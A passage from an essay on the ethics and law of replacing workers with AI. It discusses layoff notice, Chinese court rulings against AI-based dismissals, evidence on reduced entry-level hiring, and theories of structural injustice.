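Withholding notice can also be disrespectful. People can usually decide for themselves what to do about bad news, and a company that keeps it from them makes part of that decision for them. Suppose one of the forty checkers is 64 and already plans to retire in the summer. She loses almost nothing by hearing on the last day, but she might reasonably feel that the company treated her like a piece of equipment it could switch off without explanation. A month's pay would not quite answer that complaint. If the company had told her early and asked whether she would prefer the money to the notice, as Swedish employers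 often do through unions, she would have little to complain about.

An employee who is applying for other jobs usually keeps it to herself, and few people think this wrongs her employer. A company that is only considering new software can claim the same privacy. But once she has accepted another job, she is expected to give notice, and a company that has signed a contract for the software is in a similar position. On this view, the duty to warn begins when the company makes its decision. The WARN Act instead counts back from the layoff, so a company that decides a year ahead can stay silent for ten months. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that came closer to this view by requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or using AI that would affect their members, but Newsom vetoed it (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws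 in the US*).

Notice also affects when a worker's knowledge excuses the people who displaced her. It gives her the date and stops the company from withholding what it knows, but it doesn't provide another job she could take. It also doesn't make every dismissal acceptable, and some countries, including China, restrict dismissal itself.

### Staff who leave early

Employers often worry that people will stop working properly, or leave, as soon as they learn they are being laid off, and the Swedish evidence suggests this is partly right. Workers with longer notice left well before their official last day, and Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that productivity falls by about a third during the notice period. They also cite research finding lower team productivity and more absence among workers about to lose their jobs.

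The extra notice in Sweden produced gains worth about 1.16 months' pay per worker, excluding severance, which only moves money from the firm to the worker. Lower productivity cost 0.49 months' pay, and keeping people in jobs that should already have ended cost another 0.38. The net gain was therefore 0.29 months' pay, or £725 for someone who earns £2,500 a month. The uncertainty is larger than this estimate, so the true effect could be a small loss. The calculation also leaves out jobs that employers never create because they expect notice to be expensive.

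The figures suggest that what workers gain from notice matches most of its cost to employers, though they do not show that notice pays for itself. It seems fair for employers to bear that cost, since it comes from their own decision. A bonus for staying until the end can reduce it. If workers leave early for better jobs, the notice has served its purpose.

### Companies that do not know their own plans

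A company can sincerely say in March that it doesn't know whether it will need its map checkers in September. The software may fail its tests or rise in price. If the company warns everyone and then keeps them, some will have needlessly turned down a flat or taken a worse job. Procter & Gamble's range of 20–30% by 2030 illustrates how vague a genuine plan can be. It would be little help to one of the company's warehouse workers deciding whether to retrain.

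The federal rules allow sensibly for some uncertainty in an employer's plans. An employer must base its notice on the best information it has, and a later change of plan does not automatically put it in breach. If it knows which position it will eliminate but not which worker will lose their job, it must notify the person who currently holds the position. It can also make notice conditional on an event, but only if the event is definite and would necessarily lead to a layoff. The rules give the example of a plant that will close if a customer does not renew a major contract.

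Software trials rarely meet that legal standard, but a manager can still tell the staff about them. She might say, "We are testing a program until June. If it catches as many errors as you do, we will probably close the department in December." The clerk would then know which job is at risk, roughly when, and what the decision depends on, and could postpone the mortgage without resigning. A company with no plan has nothing to disclose, but one that has booked a trial, set a budget and chosen a supplier knows much more than its workers do.

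### Sixty days and a new trade

The WARN rules name retraining among the purposes of notice, but sixty days is only enough time to choose a course and perhaps begin it. Nobody can become a nurse or an electrician that quickly. Helen, the imaginary telephone operator, had time to finish her typing course, but a worker with two months' notice would have had to stop long before the end. Even the Swedish workers with nine months' notice usually took a pay cut when they moved.

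This is a good argument for longer notice, at least for people who have spent many years in one job. Swedish law already increases notice with length of service, from one month for new employees to six months for those with ten years' service. But sixty days' notice is still worth giving, because in two months the clerk can start applying for jobs, cancel a holiday and avoid signing a lease, none of which requires learning a new trade.

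Some employers have gone well beyond what notice laws require. In 2011 the Finnish phone maker Nokia replaced its own smartphone software with Microsoft's and began to cut thousands of jobs. It announced the first round in April and kept the affected staff on the payroll until the end of the year. Its Bridge programme, which ran until 2013, helped about 18,000 people in 13 countries to find another job at Nokia or elsewhere, start a business, study or pursue a plan of their own. Sandra Sucher and Shalene Gupta reported in Harvard Business Review that about 60% of these people knew what they would do next on the day their jobs ended.

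Nobody knows how many of the workers would have had a plan without Bridge, since there was no comparison group and many of them were engineers with skills that other companies wanted. Nokia also cut their jobs because it had lost ground to Apple and Google, not because it had automated their work. And it had its own reasons to be generous, since closing its factory in Bochum, Germany, in 2008 had led to mass protests and calls for a boycott. But the programme cost only about €50 million, or roughly €2,800 a person. If a company in serious trouble could afford that, a profitable one about to save forty salaries probably can too.

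## Chinese dismissal cases, 2024 to 2026: automation as the employer's choice

American notice laws mostly let an employer dismiss people once it has warned them. A Chinese employer also needs a reason that the Labour Contract Law accepts, and finding a cheaper way to do the work is not enough by itself to end one person's contract. Three companies that replaced workers with AI therefore cited a "major change in objective circumstances". All three workers challenged their dismissals and won.

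### Liu, Zhou and Wei

Liu had almost the same job as the clerk. He joined a technology company in Beijing on 1 July 2009 to collect map data by hand. Early in 2024 the company decided to collect the data automatically with AI and closed his department. It dismissed him on 26 December 2024, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision, not Force Majeure*. An arbitration commission ruled the dismissal unlawful, and two courts agreed when the company challenged the decision. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the company could not show that it had discussed with him a change to his contract, although it had most of a year to do so.

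Chinese severance pay is normally one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. If the cap did not apply, Liu would be owed 15.5 months' pay for his fifteen and a half years of service after a lawful dismissal, and 31 months' pay after an unlawful one.

From November 2022, Zhou was a quality supervisor at a financial technology company in Hangzhou, where he reviewed a language model's answers to users and filtered out illegal or private material. He earned 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,600. 张, 沈 and colleagues (2026) report in *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”*, an investigation for the newspaper Zhejiang Daily, that the company used his experience to improve the model. Around the start of 2025, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it dismissed him, citing restructuring and a need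 for fewer staff. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do his job. He won the arbitration, and the company sued in August 2025. It lost in a district court and then, in April 2026, in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

News reports make it look as if Zhou won less than he had turned down. The company offered him 311,695 yuan, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, while 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026) gives the award as 261,695 yuan. But Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* describes the award as further compensation, and the figures fit that description exactly if the offer was normal severance plus one month's salary in place of notice:

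| | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Normal severance | 286,695 |
| One month's salary in place of notice | 25,000 |
| The company's offer | 311,695 |
| Double severance, for an unlawful dismissal | 573,390 |
| Double severance minus the offer | 261,695 |

This reconstruction assumes that Zhou had received the first sum or could still collect it. The severance of 286,695 yuan, about eleven and a half months' pay, seems to cover more than his two years in the post. He had moved to the company, a new subsidiary, from a financial firm in the city, and Chinese employers generally have to count earlier service when they arrange such a transfer. On this reading, he was due about 23 months' salary in total, and the court case accounted for ten and a half months of that.

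Wei had been a graphic designer at a Guangzhou technology company for more than three years when it brought in an AI drawing system and abolished his post. It paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice, according to *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), a report from China National Radio's website (央广网). The company had also created a position for designers who could run whole projects. It told the court it had offered him this job orally, but it had no proof, and Wei said he would have accepted it if asked.

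The law was not obvious in Wei's case. *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (许, 2026) reports that the arbitrators rejected his claim. A district court then ruled for him and ordered the company to pay about 35,000 yuan more, the difference between what he had received and double severance. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling and published the case in June 2026.

### A major change in objective circumstances

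Under Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, an employer can dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong if

1. there has been a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based
2. the change makes it impossible to carry out the contract
3. the two sides have discussed changing the contract and failed to agree.

The employer must also give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, as well as normal severance.

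Most of the argument was about the first condition. Under guidance that Beijing's high court and its arbitration commission issued in April 2024, a change counts if neither side could have foreseen it when they signed the contract, and if it prevents them from carrying out the main terms or would make doing so excessively expensive or plainly unfair. The examples include natural disasters, and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production. In Liu's case, the arbitrators and judges held that adopting AI was not such a change, because the company had chosen to do it to compete, and a company should expect technology to change in the normal course of business. They held that by dismissing Liu, the company had shifted an ordinary business risk onto him.

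In Zhou's case, Judge Shi Guoqiang found that the company had ended the contract because AI was cheaper, not because the company was losing money or closing part of its business. The court also held that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Shi later said that employees and capital should share the gains from technology.

The Guangzhou judge, Chen Shiyuan, was more cautious. She said courts cannot give one answer for all cases of AI replacement. They have to ask whether replacement has become irresistible and unforeseeable in that industry and job, and whether it is beyond the employer's reasonable control. They also have to ask whether the work has disappeared for good and whether training or a transfer could keep the worker employed. Wei's company did not meet these tests because it still needed designers.

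An employer might meet Chen's standard if a new program wiped out demand for its only product within a few weeks and the employer had no other work to offer. Employers will probably find it harder over time to argue that they meet the standard, because a company that signed a contract in 2009 could say it did not foresee today's AI, but one that hires a designer in 2026 can hardly say the same.

### Foresight and who should bear the risk

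The case of the telephone operators concerned whether workers accept a risk by staying in a job when they know that technology is changing. The Chinese tribunals looked at what the employer knew. Their reasoning suggests a general argument:

1. If everyone knows that technology changes jobs, employers know it too.
2. An employer usually knows more than its workers, because it chooses the technology, the jobs and the date.
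3. It can prepare for the change at lower cost than they can.
4. It receives the savings.
5. So it should bear the risk that the change creates for its workers.

The first step appears to involve a double standard. In July 2009 neither Liu nor his employer could have known that AI would be collecting map data in 2024. The appeal court said only that companies should expect technological development. Such generic awareness is too vague to count as a telephone operator's acceptance of losing her job, so an employer can fairly ask why it should count against a company.

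A company can do much more than an employee can with the vague knowledge that automation will eliminate some jobs. Suppose that technology eliminates 2% of jobs a year and that each displaced worker loses 60,000 yuan. A company with 1,000 employees can expect about 20 such losses a year and set aside 1.2 million yuan annually to cover them, or 1,200 yuan per employee, without knowing which jobs will go. An employee who saves 1,200 yuan a year has only 18,000 yuan after fifteen years, less than a third of the loss. In practice, losses tend to come a department at a time, so the company would need to build up its reserve over several years. But it can also decide to wait a year before closing the department.

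This answer is weaker for small employers. A design studio with four staff cannot rely on averages, and its owner may know no more about AI than the staff do. The owner still sets the date and can at least tell the staff about it.

The second and fourth steps seem to matter more than foresight alone. Suppose the government announces that a factory's product will be illegal in two years. The owners can foresee the closure, but they did not choose it and gain nothing from it, so it would be odd to say that they had pushed their own risk onto the workers. Their foresight gives them a duty to warn people and plan, but it does not make the closure their doing. Liu's company also had foresight, but it chose the change and kept the savings.

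Even so, the argument does not show that adopting AI was wrong. The Hangzhou court said that employers may upgrade their technology if they also protect workers' legitimate interests, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026). The argument implies that the company should take responsibility for the consequences it can manage better than the worker can. It should offer training and suitable work if it has any, and money if it does not.

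Zhou may have a further claim, because he helped improve the system that replaced him. His employer could reply that this was his job and that it paid him for it. That reply would be fair if he knew what his corrections were for, but less fair if the company was already hiding a plan to use them to eliminate his position. Had he known, he might have asked for more money or looked for another job.

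### When competitors automate first

A company can gain from automation even when competition forces it to automate, as companies often say it does. Suppose a mapping firm earns 10 million yuan a year from its only customer and spends 6 million on 30 data collectors. A rival that uses AI offers the same maps for 7 million, so the firm will lose the customer if it does nothing. If it replaces the data collectors with an AI system for 1 million a year and matches the rival's price, its income falls by 3 million but its costs fall by 5 million, which leaves it 2 million a year better off than before.

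So competition leaves this firm little choice about whether to automate. But it can still give notice, choose a reasonable date, train some of the collectors for other work and pay some severance. The collectors earn 200,000 yuan a year each, so if they average ten years' service, normal severance would cost 5 million yuan, or two and a half years of the gain. Double severance would cost 10 million, which might be more than the firm could find. Competition is therefore a good reason to limit the payment to what firms can survive, but not to pay nothing. The 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) that Wei won was unlikely to bankrupt an employer.

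The Hangzhou ruling could give employers a reason to delay automating. The court pointed out that Zhou's employer was not facing "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties" (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*). A company in real trouble might have had a stronger case, so an employer could conclude that it should wait to dismiss people until a rival has taken half its customers, when it has less money to help them. Workers would be better off if a company that automated early and planned properly were in at least as good a legal position as one that waited.

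The Chinese government is pressing companies to adopt AI widely while trying to keep unemployment down. It is encouraging adoption rather than ordering it, so companies still choose whether to automate. But because the government promotes the technology, it has some responsibility for the workers AI replaces, and it cannot meet all of that responsibility by making employers pay. Liu Qingfeng, a technology entrepreneur who sits in the national legislature, has proposed a government-led insurance programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. This would also help workers whose employers have gone bankrupt, who may gain little from winning in court.

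### The effect on hiring

If dismissing people is expensive, companies may be slower to hire them. For a new employee, the added expected cost is small. Suppose she earns 10,000 yuan a month, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will replace her with software after three years. Double severance would then cost it three extra months' pay, or 30,000 yuan. The expected cost is 6,000 yuan, which is 1.7% of what it will pay her over those three years.

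For someone with fifteen years' service, the extra cost is 150,000 yuan. A company that wants to avoid this cost could dismiss people before they build up many years or give the work to temporary staff, and either would make long service like the clerk's rarer.

American evidence suggests that limits on dismissal can modestly reduce hiring. From the 1970s, many state courts held that an employer's policies or statements could amount to a promise not to dismiss people without good cause. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), the economists David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found that this rule reduced employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. The effect was initially largest for women, younger people and those with less education. Two other rules that limited dismissal had no clear effect, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the rule.

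The Chinese rulings are too recent for comparable evidence. The Star reports that more than 200 million people in China already do insecure gig work. A vice-president of the recruitment company Zhaopin told 张 and colleagues that firms might eventually keep full-time staff only for core and technical posts, perhaps 40% of the total. If the rulings speed up this shift, they will protect current employees but leave fewer full-time contracts for others who want them.

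### Redundancies under Article 41 and French law

Chinese law allows some dismissals that follow from new technology. Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law permits redundancies when a company introduces a major technological innovation and still has too many staff after changing their contracts. The provision applies only if the company needs to cut at least 20 people or a tenth of its workforce. The company must explain the situation to the union or all the staff 30 days beforehand, listen to their views and report its plan to the local labour authority. It must also pay normal severance.

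This helps to explain the rulings, because the official definition of "objective circumstances" excludes the situations that Article 41 covers, as China National Radio points out. A company that wants to justify dismissals by technological innovation is supposed to use the Article 41 procedure. In China, the clerk's employer could have used it, because forty people is well over the minimum. She would have had a month's warning and fifteen months' pay.

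If new software can do the work of one designer in a company of fifty, Article 41 does not apply, and the employer will usually need the designer's agreement to end the contract. This makes some sense, since a single dismissal attracts less attention and an employer could more easily use AI as a pretext for getting rid of someone it dislikes. Oddly, though, a company might do everything a worker could reasonably ask, including giving her a year's notice and seriously searching for other work for her, and still dismiss her unlawfully.

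French law deals with this situation more directly. The Labour Code lists technological change as a ground for economic dismissal, separate from economic difficulties, so even a profitable company can use it to dismiss a single employee. But the employer must first make every effort to train the employee and adapt her to changes in her job, and must look for another position for her within the company or its group. The new position should normally be of the same type with equivalent pay, and the employer can move her to a lower one only if she expressly agrees.

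Zhou's employer would probably have lost in France too if it offered him only a demotion. Wei's employer would have had to prove that it had offered him the project designer's job. The two countries differ mainly when an employer has done its best to find the worker another suitable job and found none. In France, that employer can have a valid ground for dismissal. The reasoning in Liu's case suggests that a Chinese court would still not let the employer rely on Article 40(3), unless something like Judge Chen's exception applied.

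The French rule seems closer to the moral position. If buying the software is justified and the company has done all it reasonably can for the clerk, it has not wronged her by ending her job. The Chinese reading has one practical advantage, since a judge does not have to decide whether an employer sincerely looked for another position.

### Workers after the rulings

The three men won money in court, but their jobs were gone. Zhou was 35, with a mortgage, a child who had just started nursery school and parents to support. Many Chinese technology companies consider 35 too old. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, said that losing a job at that point could have felt like "a real existential crisis". He also doubted that the state had the capacity or the interest to enforce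 its labour laws rigorously.

Few workers have gone as far as Zhou did. 张 and colleagues found twelve disputes over replacement by AI in China's national database of judgments, which is incomplete. Sixth Tone reports that Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025. Many workers settle privately or accept what the company offers. Someone in Wei's position would have had to continue after losing at arbitration, then win twice in court, to get about four months' pay. A company that expects most workers to give up may still save money by dismissing them unlawfully.

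The rulings could affect disputes that never reach a judge more than those that do. Chinese courts are not bound by earlier decisions as English or American courts are, but the authorities published these cases as examples for others to follow. Jiang Xiaotong, who represented Zhou, said that people had become far more willing to use the law. Employers' lawyers have also responded, with Taylor Wessing advising companies to offer training or another job before dismissing workers, and not simply to cite a change in circumstances.

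Even so, the August 2026 report from Michigan Public describes continuing anxiety. Elowen Wu, an economics graduate, began an internship at an AI start-up in Anhui province in June. She was shocked by how much the software could do and asked on social media whether AI would replace her. One intern's posts are weak evidence about a whole country, but she has good reason to worry, since nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work that month. The rulings offer her little reassurance because they protect people who already have an employment contract.

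## Young workers and AI: jobs that are never offered

An employer can also automate without dismissing anyone. Suppose the map company buys its software and stops replacing checkers who leave. If four of its forty checkers leave each year, the department is empty after ten years. The clerk might keep her job for most of that time. The loss falls on people still at school, who would have applied for those jobs and will never see them advertised.

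This way of automating is kinder to existing staff, and it has precedents. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes research on industrial robots in Germany, which displaced manufacturing workers without a comparable fall in total local employment, partly because service jobs grew and partly because fewer young workers entered.

### Payroll records of young workers

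The best-known evidence that AI is closing off jobs in this way comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

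Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

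The difference came from hiring, as young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The decline was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Basic pay hardly changed. Total employment in the age group fell by only 2%, because less exposed jobs were growing.

Earlier versions of the study gave the decline as 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The 19% figure comes from a simpler comparison. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since grown by four points, not the six suggested by comparing 19% with 13%.

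The size of the gap also depends on what else the researchers adjust for. This table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| none | −18 points |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| how often employers offer remote work | −15 points |
| share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
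| all three | −8 points |

The last estimate is so uncertain that the true gap could be zero. Adjusting for education halves the gap. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disruption to their schooling during the pandemic. The payroll sample also leans towards large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in that sample but only 2 in a national census survey.

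### Other explanations

The strongest rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. Software developers, for example, rank high on both measures, while electricians rank low. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching, and both are harder when senior staff work from home, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the work.

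Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure and remote work, tested separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested the two together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits the remote-work explanation. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter essay on the study, the junior share was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

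The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced by the study because its measures of remote work were very indirect. This criticism is only partly fair, since Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found a similar shift away from juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a better reply by repeating the analysis as closely as they could on their payroll records, where AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

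Interest rates may have mattered too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises research showing that adverts for jobs exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and while the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply. But the payroll gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

The newest study of public data, Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It found that young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025, relative to other industries and to older workers. The same comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them shows falls of about 15% and 18%, neither caused by language models. Unlike in the recent episode, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those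 earlier periods. Meng and Chen conclude that the figures are consistent with weaker access to these jobs but cannot show that AI is responsible.

Studies of firms that have adopted AI have had mixed results. The best designed, by Raymond and Dillon, found that GitHub Copilot cut the hiring of technical staff. Meng and Chen cite another study that associates Copilot with more hiring of junior software engineers, and Danish research that found no decline in early careers linked to AI adoption. So AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, most clearly in programming, but nobody knows how much of the 19% it accounts for.

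### Call centres

Call centres have been a way into office work for many people in poorer countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight quarterly readings are the only ones, out of 70 since 2009, that were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

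People who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely get the better office jobs that are still growing there. Among those who move to other work, about 11% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Some places have seen growth that the worldwide figure does not show. In the Philippines, an industry group reported that full-time staff in contact centres and related services had risen to 1.68 million (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. If so, the same software could prevent a school-leaver in Ohio from getting a first job but create one in Manila, at least for a while.

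### Students who left computer science

American students have already acted on what they have heard about AI. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that enrolment in four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that computer science enrolment fell another 12.4% at four-year colleges this autumn, and 10.4% among graduate students. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, and health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the changes partly to uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

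These students are in much the same position as Ruth, the imaginary telephone operator who knew that change was coming but not when. They can prepare more easily than she could, because a first-year student can change subject before she has put much time or money into it. But they are no better informed, since a student who starts now will graduate in 2030 and nobody knows which programming jobs will exist then. If the number of jobs falls by 10% and the number of graduates by 20%, those who stayed will find work more easily than before. The head of Neumont University, a private college in Utah, predicts a shortage of graduates like this. He could be right, although he has a financial interest in recruiting students.

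Advisers had told students for years that learning to code was the safest thing they could do, and Damia Sargent followed that advice. She was in her last year of school in 2022 when Neumont, then called the Neumont College of Computer Science, sent her a brochure. She enrolled in 2023, and about half of her class dropped out within three terms. She graduated in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while she looks for a job as a web developer. Given what students had been told, it would be absurd to say that she accepted the risk that AI would close the jobs she wanted. One graduate's story cannot show that AI did close them, but she could hardly have foreseen a change that economists with millions of payroll records still cannot explain.

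### Why it is hard to find anyone to blame

Suppose 1,000 firms each hire ten graduates a year, and 15,000 graduates compete for the 10,000 jobs. Each firm then decides that AI lets it manage with nine. Now 6,000 graduates miss out instead of 5,000, and each one's chance of a job falls from 67% to 60%.

The extra thousand are worse off than they would have been, so on the comparative account they have been harmed. But 5,000 people would have missed out anyway, and no one can tell which of the 6,000 rejected graduates are the extra thousand. Even if someone could, each firm has a good defence. It broke no contract and had no duty to create a tenth job. Nobody had a claim to the unadvertised post, just as the clerk had no claim to a bonus. Cutting one job out of 10,000 also made almost no difference to anyone's chances.

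Hiring fewer beginners may hurt firms as well as graduates. Every employer will want experienced staff in ten years, but a firm that trains a beginner may lose her to a competitor as soon as she is useful. Lambert and Schindler cite research suggesting that, for reasons like this, firms hire fewer beginners than would be best for society even in normal times. If AI now does the simple tasks that used to pay for a trainee's time, each firm has even more reason to leave the training to others.

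### Young's answer

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought looking for a culprit was often the wrong response to such outcomes. Her main example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), was Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and cannot find another she can afford near her work. The landlords and agents she meets mostly treat her decently and obey the law, but she and her children still face homelessness. Young called this structural injustice, an unjust outcome that many people produce while acting within accepted rules.

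Liability concerns past acts. A court asks whose act caused the damage and whether that person acted knowingly or carelessly, then makes them pay or punishes them. Everyone else is cleared of responsibility. This is the right way to deal with a manager who lies to the clerk about her job. For structural injustice, Young proposed a forward-looking responsibility. Everyone who takes part in the process shares a duty to work with others to change it, although taking part does not make them guilty.

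The duty is not the same for everyone. It depends on four things:

- **power** to change the process, which large employers, AI developers and governments have
- **privilege**, meaning how much someone gains from the process, as shareholders and securely employed senior staff may do
- **interest** in changing it, which is strongest among the people it hurts
- **collective ability**, or how easily someone can act with others, for example through a union or a professional body.

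A graduate without a job therefore has some responsibility, because she has the greatest interest in change. But she has little power, so she might owe no more than her support for a campaign. A large bank that has halved its intake can do much more, particularly if it acts with its competitors. The thousand firms could agree that each will keep its tenth trainee, or pay into a fund for those that do. Then no firm would be worse off for training people whom the others later hire. Britain has had a similar scheme since 2017. Large employers pay a levy on their pay bills, which they can recover by spending it on apprenticeships.

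### Wong on unemployment as structural injustice

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Young's account to work. Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, discusses people in rich countries who lose work against their will and on a large scale because the economy has changed, whether through automation, offshoring or something else. Wong argues that this meets Young's three conditions:

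1. The process threatens a large group with domination, or deprives them of the means to develop and use their abilities. Long unemployment costs people income, contacts and standing, and makes it hard to plan.
2. The same process gives other people more power or opportunity. Automation brings cheaper goods to customers and higher profits to owners, and it weakens the bargaining position of workers who remain.
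3. It results from many people pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, and not from one person's wrongdoing or a repressive state.

Wong argues that governments and firms affect the level of such unemployment through their decisions about education, investment and trade, so it is not simply natural. He does not blame the workers, because people are responsible only for what they can control, and many cannot afford to retrain or do not know which training would help. He usually does not blame employers either, because they have no general duty to keep anyone employed.

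Responsibility falls on everyone whose actions keep automation going, including customers who buy the cheaper goods, employees of automating firms, investors, and governments that tax the proceeds. Wong thinks each should act through the roles they already have. A company executive can pay for retraining or offer internships, and a professor can spend more time teaching skills that machines cannot easily copy. Their duty grows with their ability to help, but nobody has to give up other important commitments, and none of this requires a ban on automation.

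Wong adds that the participants generally know what they are part of. An investor in technology shares knows that the companies may eliminate thousands of jobs. The same generic awareness was too vague to excuse the telephone company, but it seems enough here because the duty it supports is equally vague. An investor who doesn't know which jobs will go cannot warn the people who hold them, but she can vote for a shareholder resolution on training.

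The argument was made for people who have lost jobs, and its first condition is harder to establish for people who never had one. Young women who came of age after a telephone exchange was automated mostly found other work. If today's graduates do as well, they will have lost an option but not the means to develop their abilities. But the condition is easily met if thousands of them spend their twenties in jobs that teach them nothing. Young people's total employment has fallen only slightly so far, which favours the first outcome, although the total doesn't show whether those in work wanted a different career.

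Wong's advice to educators is also hard to follow. In 2018, a professor who wanted to protect her students from automation would probably have taught them to code.

### Do the powerful escape, and is it only bad luck?

A serious worry is that sharing responsibility so widely excuses the most powerful participants. A company that closes its graduate scheme becomes merely a "participant", like a customer who buys a cheap chair. Wong considers a version of this objection, drawn from the philosophers David Atenasio and Maeve McKeown. McKeown describes some structural injustices as avoidable because powerful agents could change the structures but don't. Those agents may then deserve blame.

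Wong accepts this in select cases but thinks that governments and employers usually face a real conflict of priorities. Money for retraining, for example, could have supported new companies instead. That excuses some of them, but it is less convincing for a firm that could easily have afforded to train fifty people and never considered it, because the excuse covers only those who weighed their priorities. Martha Nussbaum argues in her foreword to Young's book that if someone has a responsibility to act this year and does nothing, they must be to blame next year, or it was never much of a responsibility. She seems right. People who fail to act on a responsibility must become open to blame at some stage, and this should happen soonest for those who had the most power.

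Other critics would say that the graduates have simply been unlucky. People who left university in 2009 also struggled to find work, and few of them accused anybody of injustice. If interest rates caused most of the recent decline, 2026 may be a similarly bad year, and Arnet's comparison of technological unemployment to a natural disaster would fit rather well.

But the cause of a loss does not determine whether it is unjust. Suppose Lambert and Schindler are right that remote work is the main cause. Experienced staff gain, because they value working from home highly, while beginners lose the people who would have taught them. Nobody intends this, and everyone is following the rules. It is a better example of Young's idea than AI is, and it is fairly easy to fix, for instance by having senior staff come in on the same days as trainees. A loss looks more like bad luck the less anyone could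 have done to prevent or soften it. The remedy does depend on the cause, since it would make little sense to tax AI companies to pay for the effects of remote work.

### When a diffuse risk becomes specific

While the danger is only that AI may reduce hiring somewhere, the most anyone can claim is that responsibility is shared. That changes once a particular firm has decided to cut hiring. Suppose a bank hires 200 graduates every September. In January 2027 its directors decide that that September's intake will be the last, and they tell nobody outside the boardroom. That summer, 300 students do internships that the bank advertises as the route to a job in 2028.

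Under the old plan, two in three of these interns would have received an offer. Nobody can tell which ones, so no intern can prove that she lost a job because of the decision, but she doesn't need that proof to show that the bank wronged her. A shop that keeps selling raffle tickets after it has given the prize away wrongs everyone who buys one, including the people whose numbers would never have come up. The bank has treated all 300 interns this way. Some will have turned down other internships, and a few may have paid for a course in finance.

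The bank may well be entitled to end the scheme. Its particular duties are to stop advertising a route that is closed, to tell the interns and the universities that send them, and to honour any offers it has made. It owes less to a fifteen-year-old who dreams of working there, because she has time to change her plans and a public announcement would reach her. The example suggests that a diffuse risk has become specific when

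- someone has decided, or has good reason to expect, that a particular kind of job will close at roughly a particular time
- identifiable people are making costly choices on the assumption that it will stay open, even if nobody can say which of them would have got it
- whoever knows about the change can warn them at a cost that is small compared with what they stand to lose.

The duty is stronger if the same firm encouraged those people to rely on it.

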